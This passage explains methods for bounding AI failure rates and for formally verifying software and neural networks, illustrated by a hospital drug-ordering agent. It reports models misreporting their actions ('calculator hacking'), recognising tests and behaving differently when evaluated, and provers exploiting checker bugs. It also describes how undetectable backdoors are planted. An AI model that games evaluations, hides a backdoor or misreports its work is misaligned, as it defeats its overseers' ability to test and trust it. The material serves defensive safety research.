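The added 1 treats the next request as if it were certain to go wrong. The proof compares the hospital's threshold with the one it would choose if it already knew the next answer, which is the lowest threshold that keeps the average loss on all n + 1 requests at or below α. If the requests are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the last one has the same expected loss at this threshold as the others, which is at most α. The hospital's actual threshold is at least as high, because the hospital assumed the worst about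 the last request. A higher threshold cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss at the actual threshold is also at most α.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores make more work for the pharmacist.

The method is still limited by the number of tests. Since the left-hand side is never below 1/(n + 1), 999 examples can't support a guarantee below one in a thousand. The 3/n bound would give three in a thousand for the same number of tests without failures, but it holds with 95% confidence for the particular system tested. Conformal risk control guarantees only an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so an unlucky sample of past requests can leave one hospital above α. An average below α is also compatible with a high error rate among infants.

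### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Counting only passes and failures loses information, because a model draws its answers at random and a request that got a harmless answer may have had one chance in 10,000 of getting a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They measure it for a few hundred requests and predict the highest values among many more requests.

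Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions

−log Q(n) = c · n^(−k)

when n is large. Jones and colleagues fit the constants c and k to the ten highest values in the test set and extend the curve.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes it will do so again with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. For one request in 10,000, the exponent is about 2.7, a probability of 0.2%. For one in a million, it is about 1.2, a probability between 6% and 7%. The forecast is therefore that a million users will include someone whose request has that chance of producing a harmful answer,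 even if the testers never saw one.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% came that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. They checked extrapolations of up to a factor of 1,000, which is far short of the billions of requests a popular model receives.

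The forecast assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones, and that ten points are enough to show the shape of the tail. It has no confidence level, so it isn't a guarantee in the way a 3/n bound is. It is more useful as a warning to developers that a model with no failures in testing may still fail on real requests.

Measuring the elicitation probabilities is itself expensive. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used a shortcut, the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same instructions. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, replaced the shortcut with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations (the intermediate values of its calculation) to make it more willing to do harm. Then they draw k answers from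 the altered model and correct for the alteration:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 if not, p(xᵢ) is the probability of that answer under the original model, and q(xᵢ) is its probability under the altered model. If a tenth of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is a thousandth as likely under the original, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000.

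This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. The same experiments show that testing only one answer per request can be misleading. On 313 harmful requests, the open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when it always chose the most likely words. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

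Importance sampling can give a wrong estimate without any outward sign, usually one that is too low, if the altered model hardly ever fails in one of the ways the original does. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address this by adjusting the altered model's weights until it produces the event often, while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the group that was easiest to check, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. With 128 samples per estimate, the error on events rarer than one in 10 million was typically within a factor of 16 in 95% of repeated runs. But the two models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion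 parameters, and each probability applies to one fixed prompt.

Both methods need the model's weights, which the hospital doesn't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and answers. It splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. To estimate the probability of an absurdly long answer, it keeps the tenth of prompts with the longest answers, generates variations on them, and repeats the process. If, after three such rounds, 40% of the prompts produce answers above the final length threshold, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or four in 10,000. As few as 200 evaluations can be enough.

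This works only if the testers can grade answers by how close they come to the failure. Length is easy to grade, but an order that is nearly a disaster may look like any other order. RareTrap also builds its prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as failure rates for real users.

### When use differs from the tests

The 3/n bound and the forecasts both assume that real requests resemble the tests. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used, and that users at different sites can have very different experiences of the same program.

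If no kind of request becomes more than k times as common as it was in the tests, the failure rate can rise at most k-fold. For example, the agent that gets a tenth of the orders for premature infants wrong and everything else right has an overall error rate of 0.1% when these orders are one in a hundred. If the hospital opens a neonatal unit and they rise to one in five, they become 20 times as common, and the error rate also rises 20-fold, to 2%.

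Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to get round this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by testing with real conversations. They take conversations that users had with an existing model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write it instead. They use the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release, then compare the forecast with the actual rate. Anyone who can see both figures can tell if the forecast was wrong, which most safety tests don't allow.

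Williams and colleagues studied 20 kinds of misbehaviour in several releases of GPT-5 models. Among the kinds whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time, and most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of that error to differences between the simulated and real software environments, not to changes in what users asked.

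Sampling real conversations is unlikely to reveal very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

People who search for failures are harder to account for, because there is no limit on how much more common they can make a dangerous request. They may not need much skill. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about five times in a trillion. One ordinary rewording raised that to 1.5 times in a thousand, so asking the reworded question 1,000 times would give a 78% chance of at least one harmful answer. Some methods add random noise to an input to certify that no small change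 to it alters a network's output, but rewording a sentence is not a small change in that sense.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can also detect differences between tests and real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell test transcripts from real conversations. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among the closed models the newest in each family did best. The study covers models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

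Traditional tests can be even easier to spot. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work, and it labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The rate at which it labelled the simulated conversations as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

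Those figures measure what models can do when asked directly, not whether they think about being tested without a prompt and act on it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being tested and doesn't always mention it in its written reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that on one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7, the model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in about 9% of transcripts. That share is best read as a minimum, since the model may sometimes have suspected a test without mentioning it.

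Evidence is mixed on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often a model took covert actions, but also cites work by Knecht and colleagues (2026) that found small effects at most on the answers of open reasoning models. A model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has concluded that nothing in the test is real. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

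Having pharmacists check 6,000 doses from the log avoids this problem, because those doses come from real use and the agent had no test to recognise. But patients may already have received the wrong doses by then, so for the first few months a pharmacist should probably check each dose before it goes out.

### Systems that tests cannot tell apart

A supplier may want the agent to fail only when the supplier chooses. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that the supplier can plant such a flaw so that no feasible amount of testing will reveal it.

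Their construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The dishonest supplier adds a signature check to an honest model, so that the altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise, it answers exactly as the honest model would. In text, the signature might be encoded in small choices of spacing and wording that no reader would notice.

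To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, so if forgery is infeasible, finding the backdoor by testing is too. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester has limited computing power and sees only inputs and outputs. Someone with the weights might notice the added check. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that remain undetectable to someone with the weights and the training data, but only for particular training methods that use random features, and under further cryptographic assumptions.

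The 3/n bound is still correct for a model with such a backdoor. Ordinary requests almost never contain a valid signature, so the agent does have a low failure rate among honest users. The bound doesn't apply to requests from the person with the key.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a related argument without cryptography. The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations, that the model can act on partial evidence about whether it is being tested, and that two possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. Any given set of test results is then equally likely from either model, so the evaluator cannot tell from the results which one they have, whatever rule they use to interpret them.

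The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, so the result is mathematically unsurprising. The open question is whether training really produces such pairs, and Santos-Grueiro shows that it can. Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, comply perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and behave differently when the signs were only implicit.

The theorem concerns what a model is like in every situation, including ones that nobody has tested. It doesn't contradict a bound on how often the model fails in a stated mix of situations, provided that the testers draw their sample from that mix and the model can't tell the sample from the rest. Santos-Grueiro also gives a formula for how much a partial giveaway matters:

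V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference that being in a test can make to the probability of any behaviour, and I is the amount of information, measured in nats, that the model receives about whether it is in a test. To keep V below one in a thousand, I must be below 0.0000005. Confirming that I is that small would take roughly a million samples, so ruling out rare failures still requires many samples even when the tests are very realistic.

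### Searching harder and looking inside

Testers can respond by searching for failures as an attacker would. Finding one failure disproves a claim that it never happens, but a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in use, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Unlike random sampling, a search doesn't give a failure rate. Searching is also useless against the signature backdoor, because finding a trigger would mean forging a signature.

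Evidence from inside the model can separate some systems that behave identically in tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The hospital could ask the supplier to rerun the 500 made-up requests while reducing the model's recognition that it is being tested, and to report whether the results changed.

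Such experiments require access to the model's internals, and they show only that the method worked on a model whose secret the researchers already knew. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects reliably good behaviour rather than behaviour that appears only during testing. The backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who has the weights suggest that inspection can't settle every case.

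A user may still be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input. The user picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question looks random on its own, so neither carries the attacker's signature, but the difference is still f(x). The results cover tasks where the right answers nearly follow certain kinds of simple mathematical function, which excludes tasks such as reading a prescription.

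## Proofs about the software around a model

Most of the hospital's system is ordinary software that people wrote: the database permissions, the order form, and the few lines of code that enforce the cap. For decades, proofs about such software took so much work that few projects attempted them. In 2026, AI systems began producing them for large programs that millions of people use.

### How a machine checks a proof

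For an order of q boxes of drug d, the code that enforces the cap does this:

if q ≤ cap(d), send the order; otherwise, block it

To prove something about it, a programmer needs a formal model, which is a mathematical description of what each instruction does. The programmer also needs a specification:

for every d and q, if the program sends the order, then q ≤ cap(d)

The proof has two cases. If q ≤ cap(d), the program sends an order within the cap. If q > cap(d), the program sends nothing, so it can't break the specification. One of these cases always applies, so the specification holds for every order. Proving a specification for a program with a loop takes more work, because the proof needs an invariant like the one Lamport used for the message buffer.

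The programmer writes the proof in a language such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, which breaks it into steps that each apply a single fixed rule of logic. A checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can be a small program.

The checker works the same way whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Mathematicians already use checkers this way. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted Claude's 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

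People still have to trust the checker, the formal model and the specification, which together make up the trusted base. A failed proof attempt does not establish that the program is faulty, because the prover may have missed the right argument. No method can decide, for every program and specification, whether the program meets the specification.

### A verified kernel and a quadcopter under attack

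The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program may read and change. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4's developers spent two person-years designing and writing it. They spent another 20 on verification, of which 11 went to the proof and nine to better tools. The program has about 10,000 lines of C code, and the proof has about 480,000 lines.

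Part of the difficulty was defining "correct" for a microkernel. Nobody has found a one-sentence definition like the one for a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions and is correct if the translated program does what the source code says. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, took only three person-years, including the proof.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to know whether such proofs would stop real attackers. Its HACMS programme began by giving professional hackers six weeks with several vehicles, along with their source code and documentation. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to a quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

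Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved three properties of the new version. It was memory-safe, which rules out many attacks that make a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. It dropped every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. And every valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually reach the motor controller (a liveness property). The hackers had another six weeks, again with full knowledge of the code, and failed to break in.

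The next round was closer to the hospital's situation. The engineers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's main computer into two compartments, one for the verified software that talks to the ground station and one for Linux and an unverified camera program. They then gave the hackers administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, which let them run any code there. During a flight, the hackers destroyed the camera program, but they couldn't get out of the compartment or disturb anything the quadcopter needed to fly. They also failed against a Boeing helicopter with the same arrangement.

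A failed attack is usually weak evidence of security, because a better team might succeed later. Here the proofs had already excluded whole classes of attack, so the hackers were mainly testing the proofs' premises. They didn't test the programme's assumptions that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access. The liveness proof also doesn't cover jamming, which can stop a message from reaching the quadcopter.

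### Proofs for software that already exists

Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code. Programmers who write the proof alongside the program can choose a design that makes the proof easier, while anyone verifying it later has to work out what the code was meant to do. Few people could do either. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in these methods worldwide.

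Language models have quickly changed this. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, but only 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. A year later, models were proving properties of existing programs with thousands of instructions.

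Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest such project so far, a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem. It started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a software library to see if it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on many open-source libraries. Claude turned the tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it proved that 239 test programs, covering 123 libraries, exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

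The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Measured in lines, the project produced 375 times as much proof as the seL4 team, though for a much simpler property.

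Trying to prove that programs never crash also exposed bugs, because the proof fails if a crash is possible. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of them years old. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Such an overflow lets data spill into neighbouring memory, which may let an attacker take control.

Claude also proved some stronger properties, including that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. That proof can't show whether the description matches the Python people use, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the other 850 or so turned out to be known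 edge cases.

The no-crash theorems apply to single-threaded programs on RISC-V, an open processor design, running in a mathematical model of Linux. They don't cover faulty hardware or libraries that load while a program is running. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people load these libraries that way, on x86 or ARM processors. The hospital's server almost certainly does too, so the theorems don't cover the program it runs. The hospital still benefits from the repairs, since a bug in the source code usually affects every type of processor.

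The security firm Zellic is working on x86, which is much harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the example of a routine that compares two pieces of text. The version in the RISC-V project has 14 instructions, while the one Zellic had to reason about has 316. Zellic began in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October it had a proof covering a complete x86 program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits.

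The x86 result is narrower than the RISC-V one. It covers a few small programs rather than 123 libraries. Its main theorem is that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way, but a run may still crash during start-up. The theorem also assumes a specific type of processor and that every request to the operating system for memory succeeds.

At Google DeepMind, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, on ARM processors. One property is that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. A human guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications. Other agents then searched for proofs without help and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The work took four weeks, according to a Wired report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the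 Signal Protocol Using AI*.

The agents found no new flaws in Signal. A specification that is too weak would give the same result, so the researchers also tried older versions of Signal with known flaws. The system identified those flaws and showed that the old versions could not pass. This shows that the specification is strong enough to exclude some mistakes that real programmers made, though it doesn't prove that the specification is complete. The hospital could ask its supplier to run the same test on old versions of the ordering software.

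### What a correct proof can miss

A specification can be too weak to be useful, even when it looks reasonable. Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers and writes this specification:

each number in the result is at most as large as the next one

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement that the result be in order, because an empty list contains no numbers out of order. If the result must also be as long as the input, a program that returns only zeros still passes. Requiring every number in the result to come from the input rules out that program, but still allows one that turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. The specification works only if each number must also appear exactly as often in the result as in the input. The checker would accept a valid proof for any of these four versions.

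The specification of the cap has the same weakness, because code that blocks every order meets it.

Such mistakes also happen in practice. Novaknown reports that in about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers, the checker had accepted a proof of something other than the theorem the paper claimed. This error rate is high enough that anyone relying on such a file should read the theorem statement first.

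A proof that a program never crashes does not rule out logic bugs, a large class of errors in which the program runs without crashing but breaks an unwritten rule about what it should do. For example, an order form might let users approve their own requests. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. A proof whose specification covers only those failures misses logic bugs for the same reason.

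The formal model can also differ from the real machine. Suppose the ordering program adds each new order to the quantity already on order and compares the total with a cap of 500. If the formal model uses ordinary whole numbers, it is easy to prove that the total never exceeds the cap. But the real program might store the total in 16 bits, which can hold only numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. With 400 boxes already on order, a new order for 32,500 should bring the total to 32,900, but that is too large to store, so it wraps round to −32,636. This is below the cap, so the program places the order.

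CompCert is an example of a proof that held only as far as its premises were true. By 2011, the computer scientist John Regehr and his team had found 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. A few of the bugs were in CompCert, in a part of the compiler that the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware. In the part that the proof did cover, the team found no case where CompCert produced wrong code in six years of computing time, although every other compiler they tested had such errors.

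This is also a good reason to verify compiled programs directly, as the three 2026 projects did. A proof about the machine instructions doesn't depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly.

The checker itself may also have a flaw that lets a false proof through. A mathematician is unlikely to hit on such a flaw by accident, but training that rewards an AI prover for accepted proofs also rewards it for exploiting bugs in the checker. Running several independently written checkers helps, since a false proof would have to get past all of them.

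### Whether anyone can check the assumptions

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that these problems make formal proofs harder to trust than they seem. Anyone can confirm a bug report by trying the input that causes the bug, but an error in the definitions, the model or the checker can undermine a proof that a program has no bugs of a certain kind. People therefore need to review all three, though not the proof itself.

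Keles accepts that verifying compiled programs makes the trusted base smaller, but thinks it is still huge, since it includes descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs programs. People trusted seL4 and CompCert partly because other researchers had examined them and built on them for years, and even these had bugs. Keles guesses that AI may have increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than experts can examine in that way. Keles therefore wants people to say which properties they have proved about software instead of calling it verified.

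In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues read, discuss and reuse its proof, and that nobody would do this for the long, tedious proofs of programs. Machine checkers have largely answered this objection for proofs. Keles in effect renews it for specifications, which people still have to read.

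Leip's partial answer is that every proof about x86 programs can share one model of the processor, so experts need to examine that model only once. The specification of an individual program is also much shorter than its proof. The Signal project has about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, and 6.5 million lines of proof. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read the 26,000 lines. A company could pay for that, but nobody could read the proof. It is harder to notice what the 26,000 lines leave out. According to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), the proof doesn't cover group chats, the phone apps or key generation. If an app generated keys that an attacker could guess, the attacker could read the messages even though the theorem was true.

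Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, take a position between the two. They describe how an Anthropic engineer used a couple of short prompts to have a model formalise part of the company's own software, and got 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, agree that the bugs were real. But they point out that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct, because a proof shows only that code meets its specification, and the model had written the specification too. On the other hand, Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, notes that people often don't understand the code that AI agents write for them, so they need some other reason to trust it. AI now writes code so fast that having people review every line again is hardly practical.

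Researchers are also looking for ways to check that a specification captures what its author intended. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, proposes testing whether the specification accepts the right answer to each example and rejects altered answers. For the list 3, 1, 2, a good specification of sorting accepts 1, 2, 3 and rejects both the empty list and 1, 1, 1. A specification that requires only an ordered result accepts all three, so the test reveals the mistake. Someone must choose the examples and alterations, but a domain expert such as a pharmacist could do that without reading Lean.

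Keles is right that "verified" should always come with a list of properties and assumptions. This matters most for software whose purpose is hard to define, such as Keles's example of a user interface, where correctness is partly a matter of taste. It matters less when the specification is short enough for a manager to read in full, such as "no write operation from this account changes the payroll table".

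### What this means for an AI system

The hospital's agent could run in a compartment like the one on the quadcopter, with the model in place of the camera program. The hackers on the quadcopter could run any code they wanted in their compartment and still couldn't get out. So as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, the proof doesn't depend on what the model is trying to do or how capable it is, and the hospital wouldn't need to understand the model's parameters.

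Access rules, such as the ban on writing to the payroll table, are also good targets for proof. Proofs can also cover the libraries that read incoming emails and scanned notes. Without such proofs, an attacker might send a malformed file that takes over the server before the model reads it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which runs the Safeguarded AI programme, has also turned towards verifying software.

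Weights may be the most valuable thing a model's developer has to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings meant to protect models from the most capable foreign governments. The design divides the computers into zones, uses devices that let data flow in only one direction, and has formally verified rules for communication between the zones. Spies may be able to bribe a technician or tamper with a chip, so they are a harder test than the HACMS hackers, who had no physical access.

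Finally, a proof could show that the inference code, which runs the network, performs exactly the calculation the weights define and never puts one user's request into another user's answer.

None of these proofs restricts what the agent does with the permissions it has. The agent has to be able to send orders, so the compartment must let them out, including an order for 400 boxes of the wrong drug. Verified inference code computes the network's output correctly from its parameters, even if that output is the wrong drug.

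## Proofs about neural networks

Ruling out the wrong drug would require a proof about the network itself. Such a proof usually has to show that, for a given network f, a set of inputs X and a condition on the output, f(x) meets the condition for every x in X. A verifier tries to prove this or to find a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the condition.

Many neural networks consist of units that each compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output max(0, z), an operation called ReLU. Without a nonlinear step like this, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula, and proofs about it would be easy.

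### Bounds and cases

Suppose a tiny network compares two readings of a dose, x1 and x2, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The simplest way to bound y is interval arithmetic, which calculates a range for each value in the network, one step at a time. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. So does h2, and y is therefore at most 2.

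That bound is correct but too loose, because interval arithmetic ignores that h1 and h2 depend on the same two inputs. Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact bound. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 < x2, then h1 = 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The true bound is therefore y ≤ 1, and the inputs 1 and 0 reach it. If the hospital needed to prove that y never exceeds 1.5, it could do so with the case split but not with interval arithmetic.

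Case splitting can take a great deal of computation. A unit is undecided if its sum is positive for some inputs in X and negative for others. With k undecided units there are up to 2^k combinations of positive and negative, each a separate case. Ten undecided units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90. Often many of the combinations can't occur. The dose network has two undecided units, h1 and h2, but they are never both positive, so at most three of the four combinations occur. A verifier can also discard a whole group of cases once its bounds rule out a violation in all of them.

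Probably no method avoids the explosion for every network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, credit the 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues, which introduced the verifier Reluplex, with proving that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for any of the thousands of NP-complete problems, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

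The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes every clause in a list hold, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". Write true as 1 and false as 0. This clause fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, so the unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up one such unit per clause gives the number of failed clauses. The network also has to reject inputs such as 0.5, and for that it can compute

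max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

for each variable. This is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals zero. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so verifying the networks people actually build may still be practical, and for many of them it has been.

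### Tighter bounds

Tighter bounds help in two ways: they settle some questions without any splitting, and they leave fewer units undecided in the rest. A method called CROWN gets them by keeping track of how each unit depends on the original inputs. If z lies between −1 and 1, then max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. For the dose network, this gives

h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2

h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2

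Adding the two lines cancels x1 and x2 and leaves y ≤ 1, the exact answer, with no case split. CROWN's bounds are rarely exact. When x1 = x2, the line for h1 gives 1/2 although h1 is 0, and gaps like this build up from layer to layer.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, also needs a line below each undecided unit, and any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid one. It adjusts these slopes (the α) to make the final bound as tight as possible. If that isn't enough, it splits on undecided units and adds the condition for each case to the same calculation through further adjustable numbers (the β). This lets a GPU work on thousands of cases at once. Marabou, another well-known verifier, turns the search through cases into a minimization problem. It tries to reduce to zero the total amount by which a candidate solution violates the rule max(0, z) across all units. A candidate whose total violation is zero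 is a real counterexample.

### The aircraft networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, takes in five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and picks one of five options: weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, strong right turn, or "clear of conflict".

The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software also specified properties the networks should have. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*: if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". This property is easy to state exactly because "directly ahead and approaching" translates into a range for each of the five inputs.

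When researchers first tried to verify these properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. The networks are now a benchmark at VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers settled all 186 questions about the networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The verifiers proved the property in 139 cases. In the other 47, they found a counterexample, a situation where the network does what the engineers wanted to exclude.

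Even where the property holds, the proof covers only the advice. It assumes the five measurements are correct, and it doesn't show that aircraft following the advice will avoid colliding. Showing that would require a model of how the aircraft move.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Marabou was not among the 13 entrants. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks.

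| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

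The people who propose a benchmark choose its questions and often remove the easy ones, so the 94% does not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a customer's network. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every question about it. Some of those questions allow changes to only one pixel, which probably leaves most units decided. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

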